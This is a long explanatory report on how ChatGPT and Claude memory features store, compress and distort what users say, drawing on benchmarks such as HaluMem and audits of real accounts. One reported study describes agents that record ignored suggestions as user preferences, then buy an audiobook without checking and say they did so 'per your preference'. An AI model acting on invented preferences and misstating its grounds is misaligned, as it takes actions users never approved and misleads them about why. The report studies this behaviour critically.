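Claude's first memory feature for individual users dates from August 2025, according to VentureBeat, and it stored no notes. By Khemani's account, each chat began with a blank context, and Claude could call two tools. One searched past conversations for relevant material, and the other fetched recent chats in chronological order. Both returned the original text, and the user could see each call. Willison partly confirmed this account by asking Claude to list its tools. In the notation used earlier, this design has no E or U, and the memory M is the dialogue D, so what Claude recalls depends entirely on retrieval.

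This design preserves Ruth's condition and the assistant's agreement in full, but someone has to think to look for them. If she writes in June that she is off to sign the lease, nothing in the blank context points to the deposit. She would probably get the answer if she asked Claude what they said about the lease in March, but she would have little need for the reminder if she remembered to ask.

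Anthropic added a memory summary to Claude for Team plans on 11 September 2025, for individual subscribers from 23 October and for free users on 2 March 2026, according to its *Release notes*. A model combined summaries of the user's conversations into a single synthesis, which it updated every 24 hours. Every new chat outside a project received this synthesis, and each project had a separate memory. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that the synthesis concentrated on work, so it may well have left out a brother's illness, for example. Enterprise plans can still have this version.

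On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during the conversation. Since late August, users have been able to read and edit these entries as a list of topics, each a short file. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions once that a project deadline has moved to September. The new date is available in her next conversation rather than after a daily refresh.

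The two companies moved in opposite directions within about five weeks. In June, OpenAI made a background synthesis the main form of memory, demoting the list of entries that a model wrote during chats. In July, Anthropic replaced its background synthesis with entries that a model writes during chats. Both companies still keep the transcripts, and Claude can still search them on paid plans. Using model-written notes is therefore a design choice, as are the form of the notes and when the model writes them.

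A model that writes memories during the chat has the user's words in its context, but it may store a remark that the user takes back ten minutes later. A background process can use how the conversation ended and what came up the following week, but because it summarizes many chats at once, it can easily lose a condition attached to a single request.

The newest design also keeps sensitive topics such as "your health" out of Claude's memory by default. It is unclear whether a brother's illness counts. If it does, Claude would have no note about Ruth's brother in April, so it could not bring him up by mistake unless it searched her old chats. In May, when she mentions sorting through his flat, it would have no note that he had been ill. She could turn sensitive topics on then, but Claude saves them only from that point on, so the March conversation would remain only in the transcript.

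The move to the new system could lose some memories. Anthropic told users who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move that they could export their old memory until 9 September 2026 and paste the missing part back in. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from the daily summary, but a topic now stays in memory after the conversation it came from is deleted. The text that would confirm or correct the entry may therefore no longer exist.

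Since November 2025, Claude has summarised the earlier messages when a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, according to Anthropic's notes. Late in a very long chat, Claude may therefore know the beginning only from its own summary, not from the original words.

### Why companies write notes, and what Willison objects to

Both companies store the transcripts anyway, so that users can reread their chats. But a model can read notes faster and with less computation, and notes take up less of its context window. Computing costs have also affected which users get which features. OpenAI says it could offer dreaming to free users only after cutting the computation needed to serve them to about a fifth of what it had been.

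Another advantage of notes is that one already in the context can affect a reply even when nobody thought to search for it. This lets a vegetarian get suitable recipes without repeating that she is vegetarian, and Ruth needs the same help on the day she signs.

Willison objects to this feature. Shortly after the 2025 change, he gave ChatGPT a photograph of his dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. It added the costume, but also a large "Half Moon Bay" sign he had not asked for. According to ChatGPT's reply, the sign matched the setting of the photograph, and he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. In another case, he was testing whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, and had to start again when he realised it could have got his location from earlier chats.

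He complains that good results from a language model depend on controlling its context, and that the summary took this control away. He could read the old list of saved memories and delete whatever was unhelpful. The new system put material he had not chosen into every chat, where it could change the output without his noticing.

He does live in Half Moon Bay, and he would have objected just as much if every line of the summary had been true. But inaccuracy is worse when users can't see which notes reached the model, because they will find a false note only when it produces something odd. Most false notes would have less noticeable effects than the road sign behind the dog.

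Willison grants that the feature is closer to what many people assume an AI can do, and that the details in the summary of him were fairly well chosen. He asked for memory that stays inside a project, and OpenAI released that in August 2025. He also praised Claude for making its searches visible. ChatGPT now lists sources under some personalised replies, although OpenAI says these sources may not show every factor that shaped a response.

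### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes, and when | From what | What reaches a new chat | What stays word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories (2024; now a legacy option) | A model, during the chat, with or without a request | The current conversation | Entries from the list | Transcripts, with no link from the entries |
| ChatGPT with chat history (April 2025) | A model, during the chat and in the background | The current conversation and past chats | Saved entries, a summary, and some recent messages from the user | Transcripts; the selected user messages |
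| ChatGPT Dreaming V3 (June 2026) | A model, in the background | Many past chats and, on some plans, files and connected apps | Context that the system judges relevant | Transcripts |
| Claude chat search (August 2025; still on paid plans) | Nobody | – | Nothing until Claude searches, then original text | Transcripts, which the search uses directly |
| Claude daily summary (September 2025; now on Enterprise plans only) | A model, every 24 hours | Past chats, separately for each project | The whole synthesis | Transcripts |
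| Claude topics (July 2026) | A model, during the chat, with or without a request | The current conversation | Entries that Claude reads as it works | Transcripts, which an entry can outlive |

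## What is left out when conversations become short entries

All of these designs except Claude's chat search rely on notes that are much shorter than the conversations behind them. Writing such notes is lossy compression, which means that nobody can rebuild the original from the short version. JPEG is also lossy, but its designers knew roughly which details the eye would overlook, so they could discard those. The designer of a memory system has a harder job, because what a user will miss depends on what she asks later.

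### Choosing before anyone has asked

A memory system has to choose what to keep before it knows what the user will ask. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the "write-before-query barrier" in *From Lossy to Verified*. In their example, a system shortens a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences". The entry is true, but it doesn't help when the user asks whether a snack is safe.

Some kinds of detail are especially easy to lose. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, list exact values, units, dates, negations, rejected options, and the difference between a question left open and one that never came up. They work for xmemory, whose product stores facts in fixed fields, so they have an interest in finding fault with summaries. But their list is plausible, because each of these details takes up only a few words of a long chat,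 and a summary reads just as smoothly without them.

### Why the entry alone cannot restore what it lost

Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the notation used earlier, D is the dialogue and M is the stored memory. Let Y be the correct answer to some later question about the conversation. Then:

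I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; D)

In words, the memory contains at most as much information about the answer as the conversation did. This holds because the system computes M from D, so anything M reveals about Y must have come from D. The size of the loss is:

I(Y; D) − I(Y; M) = I(Y; D | M)

The right-hand side is how much more someone who has read the memory could learn about the answer from the transcript. It is zero when the entry keeps everything relevant to the question. For example, "User is vegetarian" may keep all that matters for choosing a recipe, but it doesn't record when she said it.

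The same inequality applies to every later step. If a system rewrites M as M′ without consulting anything else, then I(Y; M′) ≤ I(Y; M), however capable the rewriting model is. To recover lost detail, the system needs another source, such as the transcript or the user repeating it.

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) gave three language models a set of notes and changed only one entry. Removing that entry raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points on questions that only it could answer. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that a more capable model could recover more from a partly preserved source, but nothing from one that the memory had dropped entirely. Models that answered anyway gave a wrong value with confidence. The paper's subtitle calls a lossy memory "worse than an empty one". That has some merit for those models, since an empty memory is easier to notice,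 but a model that says it does not know avoids the problem.

### A chat of 2,100 words in three entries

Suppose Ruth's March chat ran to 2,100 words, and a more generous system than the one in the original example stored three entries of seven words each:

- User has a brother who is ill.
- User is signing a lease in June.
- User wants a reminder about her deposit.

The transcript answers all of the following questions:

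1. Is her brother ill?
2. Is she signing a lease in June?
3. Does she want a reminder about the deposit?
4. Must the reminder come before she signs?
5. Did the assistant agree to give it?
6. Does she want only one reminder?
7. Did she ask the assistant not to mention her brother?
8. Did she say herself that he was ill, or did the assistant guess?

Suppose, for simplicity, that both answers to each question are equally likely and that the answers are independent of each other. The transcript then contains eight bits of information about these questions, and the entries contain three. The system has kept three of the eight answers in a hundredth of the words, which is quite good for a summary.

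Each of the other five answers had two possibilities, so 2⁵ = 32 sets of answers fit the same three entries. A model that has only the entries will answer a randomly chosen question from the eight correctly 3/8 + (5/8 × 1/2) = 11/16 of the time, or about 69%. Its chance of getting all eight right is 1 in 32.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, give a lower limit on such errors that holds for any method of compression:

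P(error) ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer before reading the memory, B is the number of bits the memory can hold, and N is the number of possible answers. If the eight answers count as one combined answer, H is 8, B is 3 and N is 256. The formula gives (8 − 3 − 1)/8, so the model must be wrong at least half the time. Its error rate in this example is 97%, far above that limit, but no wording of the three bits could bring it below half.

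One short entry would have been enough if it had been clear in March that only the fifth question would matter. Colaco and Lahjouji argue that methods that choose what to keep before the question arrives, and cannot go back to the original conversation, all eventually drop something needed to answer it.

A model can often do better than chance when it guesses a detail that an entry left out. For example, most people who want a reminder about a deposit want it before they sign, so a model would guess that and usually be right. But the guess is based on what people in general want, so it will be wrong for a user who asked for something unusual.

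### How HaluMem tests memory systems

*HaluMem*, which Chen and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, measures how much real systems leave out, with separate scores for extraction, updating and question answering.

For each of 20 simulated users, the researchers drew up a profile and a life story, divided the story into events, listed the points an assistant should remember from each event, and then generated the conversations. The medium set has 30,073 exchanges, 3,467 questions and 14,948 memory points: 9,116 persona facts (such as interests and beliefs), 4,550 events and 1,282 points about relationships. Eight people checked more than half of the conversations and judged about 96% of the memory points and questions correct.

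Chen and colleagues ran the conversations in order through Mem0, a graph-based version of Mem0, Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep. Developers build these systems into their own assistants. Chen and colleagues measure extraction by recall, the share of memory points that a system correctly extracted, and by two further ratios:

accuracy = total score of the stored entries / number of stored entries

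false memory resistance = distractors kept out / distractors planted

To score accuracy, GPT-4o compares each entry with the conversation and the list of memory points. An entry scores 1 if these sources support everything in it, and 0 if they support none of it or contradict it. An entry that mixes supported and unsupported claims scores one half. For example, "User's sister is ill in Leeds" would score one half if the user mentioned an ill sister but never mentioned Leeds.

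Because half-right entries earn half marks, an accuracy of 61% means that between 39% and 78% of entries are faulty. The share is 39% if every faulty entry is wholly wrong and 78% if every one is half right. Chen and colleagues' overall figures don't show where in that range a system falls.

### What the systems kept

The table gives percentages for the medium set, followed by those for a longer set with the same memory points and questions.

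| System | Recall | Accuracy | False memory resistance | Required updates made | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 / 3.2 | 60.9 / 46.0 | 56.8 / 87.7 | 25.5 / 1.5 | 53.0 / 28.1 |
| Mem0 (graph) | 43.3 / 2.2 | 61.9 / 41.3 | 55.7 / 88.4 | 24.5 / 1.5 | 54.7 / 32.4 |
| Memobase | 14.6 / 6.2 | 32.3 / 25.6 | 80.8 / 85.4 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 35.3 / 33.6 |
| MemOS | 74.1 / 81.9 | 59.6 / 43.8 | 44.9 / 28.9 | 62.1 / 65.3 | 67.2 / 64.4 |
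| Supermemory | 41.5 / 53.0 | 60.8 / 29.7 | 51.8 / 36.9 | 16.4 / 17.0 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 / 37.4 | 55.5 / 50.2 |

Zep has no extraction scores because its software cannot list the entries made from a given conversation.

On the medium set, most systems missed more than half of what they should have stored. Their weighted recall, which counts important items more and gives credit for partial extraction, was higher, at 65.0% for Mem0. Much of what Mem0 left out was therefore minor or partly preserved, at least by the benchmark's ranking of importance.

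MemOS wrote 71,793 entries, nearly five for every memory point. Mem0 wrote 16,291, which was still more than one per point, but it missed most of the points, so the problem was partly what information it recorded.

Overall accuracy was below 62% for every system, but entries on the subjects in the benchmark's list scored between 86% and 92%. If the published averages count each entry equally, the remaining entries from Mem0 and from MemOS must have averaged about 14%. The systems may have stored a lot of unsupported material, or GPT-4o may have scored true details too low when they were missing from its list.

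Updating went worse than extraction. Mem0 made 25.5% of the required changes correctly, missed 74.0%, and got less than 1% wrong. The last figure is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that makes few updates has few chances to make a wrong one. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the missed updates to extraction, since a system cannot revise an entry that it never wrote. Some of the misses may instead be retrieval failures, because the researchers looked for each update only in the ten entries that the system judged most relevant and would have counted an update stored elsewhere as missing.

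No system answered more than 68% of the questions correctly, and even these scores overstate how good the records are. Of the 3,467 questions, 828 are about something the user never mentioned, so the correct answer is that it is unknown. A system with an empty memory could score up to 24% by giving that answer every time.

How much the systems captured depended somewhat on the kind of information. Counting both new and updated points, Chen and colleagues found that Mem0 captured 33.7% of persona facts, 29.7% of events and 27.8% of relationship points. Supermemory captured 32.1% of persona facts but 20.7% of relationship points. Chen and colleagues suggest that stable traits are easier to capture than events and changing relationships. MemOS, however, captured a slightly smaller share of persona facts (59.8%) than of events (63.4%) or relationship points (62.4%).

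The long set adds unrelated material, such as maths problems and general-knowledge questions, until each user's history reaches about a million tokens. On this set, Mem0 stored only 2,433 entries, and its recall fell to 3.2%. MemOS stored 99,462, and its recall rose to 81.9% while its accuracy fell to 43.8%. Mem0 also appeared much better at resisting distractors, only because it stored so little of anything.

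Chen and colleagues attribute these changes to difficulty telling valuable information from irrelevant material. That may be right, but the collapse in Mem0's output could also have a technical cause, such as how the software handles very long inputs. Either way, many people use an assistant mostly for tasks that have nothing to do with their lives, so the long set may be closer to ordinary use in this respect.

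### How far to trust the HaluMem figures

The benchmark is closely connected to MemOS, the system with the best recall. Six of the benchmark's nine authors work for MemTensor, a Shanghai company that also hosts the benchmark's code, and seven of the nine co-wrote the paper that describes MemOS. They do report poor results for MemOS, including the worst resistance to distractors on both sets. But people who build a memory system have ideas about what memory should contain, and those ideas can shape both the system and a test of it.

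Zhu and colleagues' results provide a partial check on HaluMem's. They counted the questions a system got wrong because its notes lacked evidence that they could find in the original text. On LoCoMo, an older collection of long conversations, this happened for 23.3% of questions with Mem0 and 17.1% with MemOS. MemOS again did better than Mem0, but by a much smaller margin than on HaluMem. LightMem, which HaluMem did not test, did better than both, at 14.7%. On LongMemEval, another benchmark, Mem0's figure was 29.6%. These are shares of questions rather than of memory points, so they cannot confirm HaluMem's recall figures, but they suggest that omissions are common outside HaluMem too.

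The conversations are also synthetic. Real users hint, change the subject, and mention an illness in the middle of a question about trains, so facts may be easier to find in a dialogue written to convey a list of them. GPT-4o helped write the profiles, answered the questions and graded the answers, so any weakness it has could affect all three steps. None of the six systems is the memory in ChatGPT or Claude. The figures show that extraction can lose a great deal, but they can't be used to estimate what either product would keep of Ruth's March conversation.

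### When a model rewrites its own summary

HaluMem tests what a system keeps as conversations come in. Some designs also rewrite the whole memory periodically, and each rewrite can lose something. If a condition has a 99% chance of surviving each nightly rewrite and never returns once lost, its chance of surviving 90 nights is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. Losses build up this way only if the system works from its own previous summary, because a system that goes back to the transcripts each time can recover what it dropped.

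*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the gradual loss "summarization drift". Its hypothetical example is an instruction never to call a company's live database directly, which survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a change of meaning, in which the record of a mild preference grows stronger with each rewrite until the assistant acts against what the user wants. Both examples are illustrations, not measurements. Colaco and Lahjouji say that researchers almost never measure repeated compression, although agents do it constantly.

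In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) planted facts in simulated histories of 50 sessions and used fixed rules to check whether each fact was still in memory at the end. They tested ten memory systems with several language models. Three of the systems keep the whole memory in the prompt and have the model rewrite it. The table shows the percentage of planted facts missing from memory by session 50 for these three and, for comparison, for Mem0, which extracts separate facts.

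| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managed | 76 | 9 | 17 | 1 |
| Summarize | 88 | 56 | 22 | 60 |
| Consolidating | 88 | 97 | 30 | 88 |
| Mem0 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 24 |

Better models nearly eliminated the losses when the model managed its own notes, but not in the other two rewriting systems, where the newer Haiku lost far more than the older one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a memory with a tight length limit loses facts under every model they tried. They also found that systems that extract separate facts lose most of them at the first writing, while rewriting systems go on losing facts as the history grows.

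Mem0 lost much less here than in HaluMem, where it missed 57%. This may be partly because the planted facts are single values, such as a budget, which are easier to store than a point with several parts. A system's omission rate evidently depends a good deal on what the testers plant in the conversations.

The Consolidating system tracked changing values well but lost the ones that never changed. It could therefore lose a promise like the one about the deposit, which nobody has reason to mention between March and June.

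Replacing the model that maintains the memory can also cause losses. In some runs, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and kept everything else the same. In the worst case, the share of stored facts that remained at the end was 64 percentage points lower than without the replacement. Retention hardly changed in systems that retrieve separate entries or the original text. Companies replace their models regularly, so it would be useful to know whether the memories their products compose have similar losses.

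Information that is kept may also change in meaning. Liu and Zhao followed entries through repeated rounds of extraction and merging, and counted those that now misstated when something happened or whether it was planned, uncertain or done. With the model Gemma, timing errors rose from 8% of entries at extraction to 70% by the fourth round, and errors about whether something was planned, uncertain or done rose from 16% to 78%. With Qwen, both kinds of error passed 90%. Liu and Zhao warn that the entries under study and the settings also differed between rounds, so the rewriting may not have caused the whole increase.

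In an example from HaluMem, a simulated user named Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy, and elsewhere the conversations describe her friends and contacts as supportive. The memory entry has her actively building the academy, with these people supporting that effort. The conversations establish neither claim, but both are close to something they do contain, so the change can look small.

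*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found similar trouble in notes that agents keep about how to do tasks. In the clearest case, an agent did worse on the same problems it had built its notes from. Forbidding the model to edit old notes in place raised the score by 6.8 points. Hiding the old notes as well while it wrote new ones raised it by 26.8 points, which suggests that earlier mistakes influence later notes even when the model leaves the old notes unedited. These notes hold lessons about tasks rather than facts about a user, but the process is much the same.

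Rewriting has benefits. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent lost 8 points of recall overnight, when its memory was rewritten, but finished with 76% recall, while an agent without rewriting finished with 14%. The experiment used only three histories. Still, a memory of limited size has to make room for new notes, and merging old ones may well preserve more than dropping them. That doesn't mean merging preserves the details that a promise depends on.

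### Conditions, speakers and order

A promise can survive all this in some form and still become useless or misleading. Three losses matter most.

Short entries can leave out conditions. If a user asks an assistant not to mention her brother unless she does, the system might store only "User does not want her brother mentioned." HaluMem would probably give this entry full marks for accuracy and, under the weighted measure, half marks for completeness, so omitting the condition would lower the system's score very little.

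Short entries can also lose who said what. "User wants a reminder about her deposit" records Ruth's request but not whether the assistant agreed to it. HaluMem has no category for this omission because its memory points describe the user, never the assistant's commitments. Its distractors even create a slight incentive to omit those commitments, since they reward a system for ignoring what only the assistant said. This is sensible when the assistant is wrong about the user's life, but "I'll remind you" is also something only the assistant said. A developer who tunes a system to ignore such remarks may lose the assistant's promises along with its mistakes.

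Short entries can leave out the order in which a user said things. If Ruth asked for a reminder and also told the assistant not to bother, two undated entries would not show which came later, so the assistant could not tell from them whether to remind her.

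## Entries that record what the user did not say

Each of Ruth's three entries left something out, but what it did say was true. A memory can also contain statements that no conversation supports, and a user is less likely to notice these. If the memory has no record of her lease, Ruth will find out when she next mentions it, but if it lists a low-salt diet she has never followed, she may get bland recipes for years without knowing why.

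### Confabulation in people and in models

In psychology, confabulation usually means producing a false memory without intending to deceive anyone. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial report, states that patients who confabulate feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. *Stranger than Fiction* describes one such patient, Henry, who has a poor memory because of damage to the frontal part of his brain. He correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry is sincere, but he has no reliable memory to draw on, so he fills the gap with something plausible.

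The word fits a language model in some respects. A model can write a false entry without aiming to deceive, and the entry is usually plausible and rarely marked as uncertain. But Henry has lost the memory he needs, whereas a model that extracts entries has the conversation in its context window as it writes, so its mistake is closer to misreading than to forgetting. The comparison works better for a model that uses the entry months later without the transcript. That model has only the entry to go on, and if the user asks where the information came from, it may make a second false statement to explain the first.

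*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues against the many definitions that require a confabulation to be false, because the same faulty process can produce a true memory on one occasion and a false one on another. By the same reasoning, an unsupported memory entry counts as confabulated even if it is true. For example, a correct guess about a user's diet still counts, because the system that made it will make other guesses that may be wrong.

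### Reading too much into a request

People tell assistants what they want far more often than they describe themselves, so a memory system has to infer a good deal about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* gives an example from a real ChatGPT account. The user wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." Most people who ask for this probably do like Nirvana, but some are making a playlist for a friend, and the entry records the inference as fact.

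Some inferences are safer because they stay close to what the user asked for. When another user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy through the day, ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The risk grows when a system infers a lasting preference from a single request, and then a description of the person from that preference. If Ruth asks for low-salt recipes in the week her brother is staying, "User asked for low-salt recipes" is accurate, "User prefers low-salt food" is a guess, and "User is health-conscious" is a further guess based on the first.

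Some users object to what an AI companion has inferred about them. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One user often confided in a companion, which inferred that the user wanted a listener more than guidance. "I do not need him to be a listener," the user said. Another complained of being treated as introverted in every situation, though correcting the companion sometimes helped. The users were describing the companions' replies, so a stored entry may not have caused every mistake. The sample is also too small to show how common the problem is.

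### Stories and other people's papers

Users who are writing fiction tell the assistant many things that aren't true of their own lives. In another case from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation than travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT stored that the occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand", a job the user hadn't specified in the message. The entry also doesn't mention a story, so a model that reads it later could easily mistake the character for a friend of the user's with a new job.

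Often only a few words in an entry show that an event is fictional. The same study quotes the entry "User has reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model." Without "in their model", the user would appear to have changed a real constitution.

Role-play makes the separation harder. Guo and colleagues interviewed someone who used a single app both for stories with several characters and for talking about daily life. With such a user, a memory system would have to decide who was speaking in each remark. The record can also be wrong about the fiction itself. Another interviewee had to tell a companion "That episode does not exist" after it invented a romantic past for a character.

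An assistant may wrongly assume that an uploaded file or pasted text describes the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* describes a user who uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter based on "my experience", after which ChatGPT stored a name as the user's. That entry is correct if the file was the user's own CV, but the same inference would record the wrong name for a father who uploaded his daughter's CV and asked for a letter in her voice.

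Even researchers sometimes assume that whatever a user mentions is about the user. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used a language model to look for health information in ChatGPT accounts. They told it to treat any symptom, drug or lab result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said she was asking for someone else. Under that rule, if Ruth asked about the side effects of her brother's medicine without mentioning him, the model would attribute his illness to her.

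### The assistant's words credited to the user

Users ignore some of the many suggestions an assistant makes. If extraction doesn't record who made a suggestion and how the user responded, it can store an ignored suggestion as the user's preference. HaluMem, by Chen and colleagues, includes distractors that test for a related error.

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested suggestions directly. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version the user says, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." In another she instead asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. The researchers placed each exchange in a simulated history of 18 sessions and later gave the assistant a request to which the arrangement would apply.

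They ran these histories through two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two language models. When the agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. Turning memory on also made the agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out a proposal that the user had ignored.

In one case, the assistant suggests choosing audiobooks read by their authors over those read by celebrities, and the user replies, "When does my passport expire?" LangMem, one of the memory systems in the study, then stores that the user prefers author-narrated audiobooks and cites as evidence a memoir she never chose. When she later asks for another audiobook, all four language models in the test buy the author-narrated edition without checking, and one says it did so "per your preference". As with Henry's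 adopted children, the invented choice makes the first mistake look better founded than it is.

The 86% is a share of the ignored proposals that the agents stored, so it doesn't measure how many they discarded. The histories are synthetic, and neither agent uses the memory in ChatGPT or Claude. But in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found that users did not respond at all to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals. The error also fits the finding by Ranjan and colleagues that models often attribute their own words to someone else.

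Storing only proposals that the user explicitly accepts would be too strict. In WildChat, users accepted another 41.3% of proposals implicitly, for example by carrying on as though the matter were settled. Whether silence means acceptance also depends on the proposal. If the assistant offers to remind Ruth about her deposit and she moves on to removal vans, she has probably accepted, since a reminder would do her no harm. It would be rash to conclude that she agreed if the assistant had instead offered to negotiate with her landlord.

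### Entries that support each other

Once a false entry is in the store, a model may use it as evidence for another. Suppose a user says in May that she is sorting through her brother's flat, and the system stores "User's brother has died." In July she asks for help wording some thank-you cards, and it stores "User is thanking people for their condolences." In fact her brother has gone to live with a cousin, and the cards are for the friends who carried his furniture. Each message gave only weak grounds for mentioning a death, but the two entries appear to confirm each other, and a check for contradictions within the store would find none.

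An entry that was right at first can also become false when a system revises it. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors in memory systems to their causes, found cases of this in Mem0. In one, a user mentioned in an August conversation an artwork made "last week". Mem0 extracted this correctly, but when it revised the entry, it kept almost the same wording and attached it to a date in October, so "last week" now referred to the wrong month.

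### Two thousand entries from real accounts

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (February 2026) gives the best available evidence of how often ChatGPT stored things that users had not said. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers used ChatGPT data donated by 80 people recruited through a paid-research site, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States, and most of the others in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

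The data show each time ChatGPT used its memory tool, so the researchers could pair every entry with the message just before it. ChatGPT made 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations with 65 of the 80 people. Just over half of the entries described a mental state, most often something the user wanted or preferred. Such entries are easier to get wrong than a name or a job title, because people seldom state their preferences outright.

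The researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found a request to remember for only 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT made the other 96% without a detected request. The search may have missed some requests, because the trigger words listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. It probably didn't miss many, since Zaman and Hoque searched a larger set of accounts for trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and still classed 95.36% of entries as unrequested.

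To measure support, the researchers gave GPT-4o each entry along with earlier text from the same account, and asked it to rate how well the text supported the entry. Against the fullest text, the results were as follows:

| Rating | Share of entries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% | 1,579 |
| Logically inferred | 14% | 287 |
| Weakly supported | 5% | 103 |
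| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | 82 |

Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 entries themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

The last two rows total 9%, or about 185 entries, which is roughly three for each of the 65 accounts. The average account had about 32 entries. If each entry independently had a 9% chance of lacking good support, an account of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing no such entry (0.91³² ≈ 0.05). Errors may well cluster in certain accounts, so the true share of unaffected users could be higher. The log records what ChatGPT wrote, and users may have deleted some of these entries before the study.

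The entries that GPT-4o rated as logical inferences are harder to classify. Few users would object to the one about diet and energy. The entry about Nirvana was only weakly supported. Someone who wanted a record of only what users said would have to count both kinds, which brings the total to 23%, or about seven entries per account.

### Is that a faithful memory?

The researchers conclude that ChatGPT's memories faithfully represent most of what users said. In the abstract, they support this with a higher figure than the 77%, stating that 84% of the memories "are directly grounded in user context". In the body of the paper, however, the 84% comes from a test that calculates what fraction of the words in an entry also occur in the comparison text. The figure therefore appears to be an average share of matching words, not a share of entries. An average of 84% is possible even if every entry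 contains a word that the user never used.

Word matching is also a poor test of meaning. Every word of "User is ill" occurs in "User has a brother who is ill", so the false entry would score 100% against the true one. The test can't detect a missing "not", a joke, or a change in who is speaking.

The comparison text causes a second problem. The researchers used four versions of it, each including everything in the one before:

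| Text compared with the entry | Matching words | Average rating by GPT-4o (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The message just before the entry | 47% | 3.40 |
| The user's earlier messages in that conversation as well | 63% | 4.11 |
| Earlier entries from that conversation as well | 70% | 4.11 |
| Entries from past conversations as well | 84% | 4.25 |

The paper calls the last version the full user history, but by its definition, this history represents past conversations by the entries ChatGPT made from them. A false entry from January can therefore count as support for a similar entry in March. For example, when "User likes Nirvana" is compared with the request for similar bands, only "Nirvana" has an exact match. If the store already contains "User likes jazz", then "User" and "likes" also match, and the entry scores 100% even though the user has said nothing more about Nirvana.

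The researchers suggest that earlier entries may influence later ones, which would explain the rise to 84%. The rise could also occur because a longer text contains more words to match, and most entries begin with "User".

The second row, which contains only the user's own words, is probably the fairest comparison. Using the current message alone would be too strict, because an entry may properly summarise several messages. In the second row the match falls to 63%, but the average rating is 4.11, close to the 4.25 for the full version. So entries that support each other can't explain much of the good result from GPT-4o, though they may explain much of the 84%.

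GPT-4o was also given only the user's messages, not the assistant's replies or any uploaded files, so some of the 185 entries are probably sound. The name taken from an uploaded file got the lowest possible rating in the comparison with the current message, although it may well have been correct. If a user replied "yes, the second one" to a list of options, GPT-4o could not see what the second one was.

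Other errors may have gone the opposite way. The researchers say the participants had talked to GPT-4o, so the same model seems to have written the entries and then judged them. A model that tends to make a certain inference when writing entries may also tend to accept it when judging them. The agreement with human raters is reassuring, but it was measured on only 50 entries.

The study measures only what ChatGPT stored, so omissions don't lower its figures. The 1,058 conversations contain 22,971 messages from users, and about one in eleven led to an entry. The researchers trained other models to predict what ChatGPT might have stored from the rest, but they did so to estimate the privacy risk, not to judge which of those messages deserved an entry. Like HaluMem's accuracy score, the study's rating would also miss an entry that leaves out a condition the user stated.

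The study supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. When ChatGPT saved a memory under the old system, the user had usually said something close to it, which suggests that wholesale invention is uncommon. But a user with an average-sized list should expect a few entries she wouldn't recognise, and the list wouldn't mark them.

### Newer accounts and the new system

All of these entries come from the old list of saved memories, and the error rate of Dreaming V3 could be quite different. Later chats might help correct a wrong guess, but combining many chats also creates more chances to wrongly connect two unrelated remarks.

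The audit by Zaman and Hoque, from September 2026, is larger and more recent, but it examines health privacy and doesn't rate whether the conversations support each entry. Its 7,051 entries also predate the new system. They come from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their data in February 2026.

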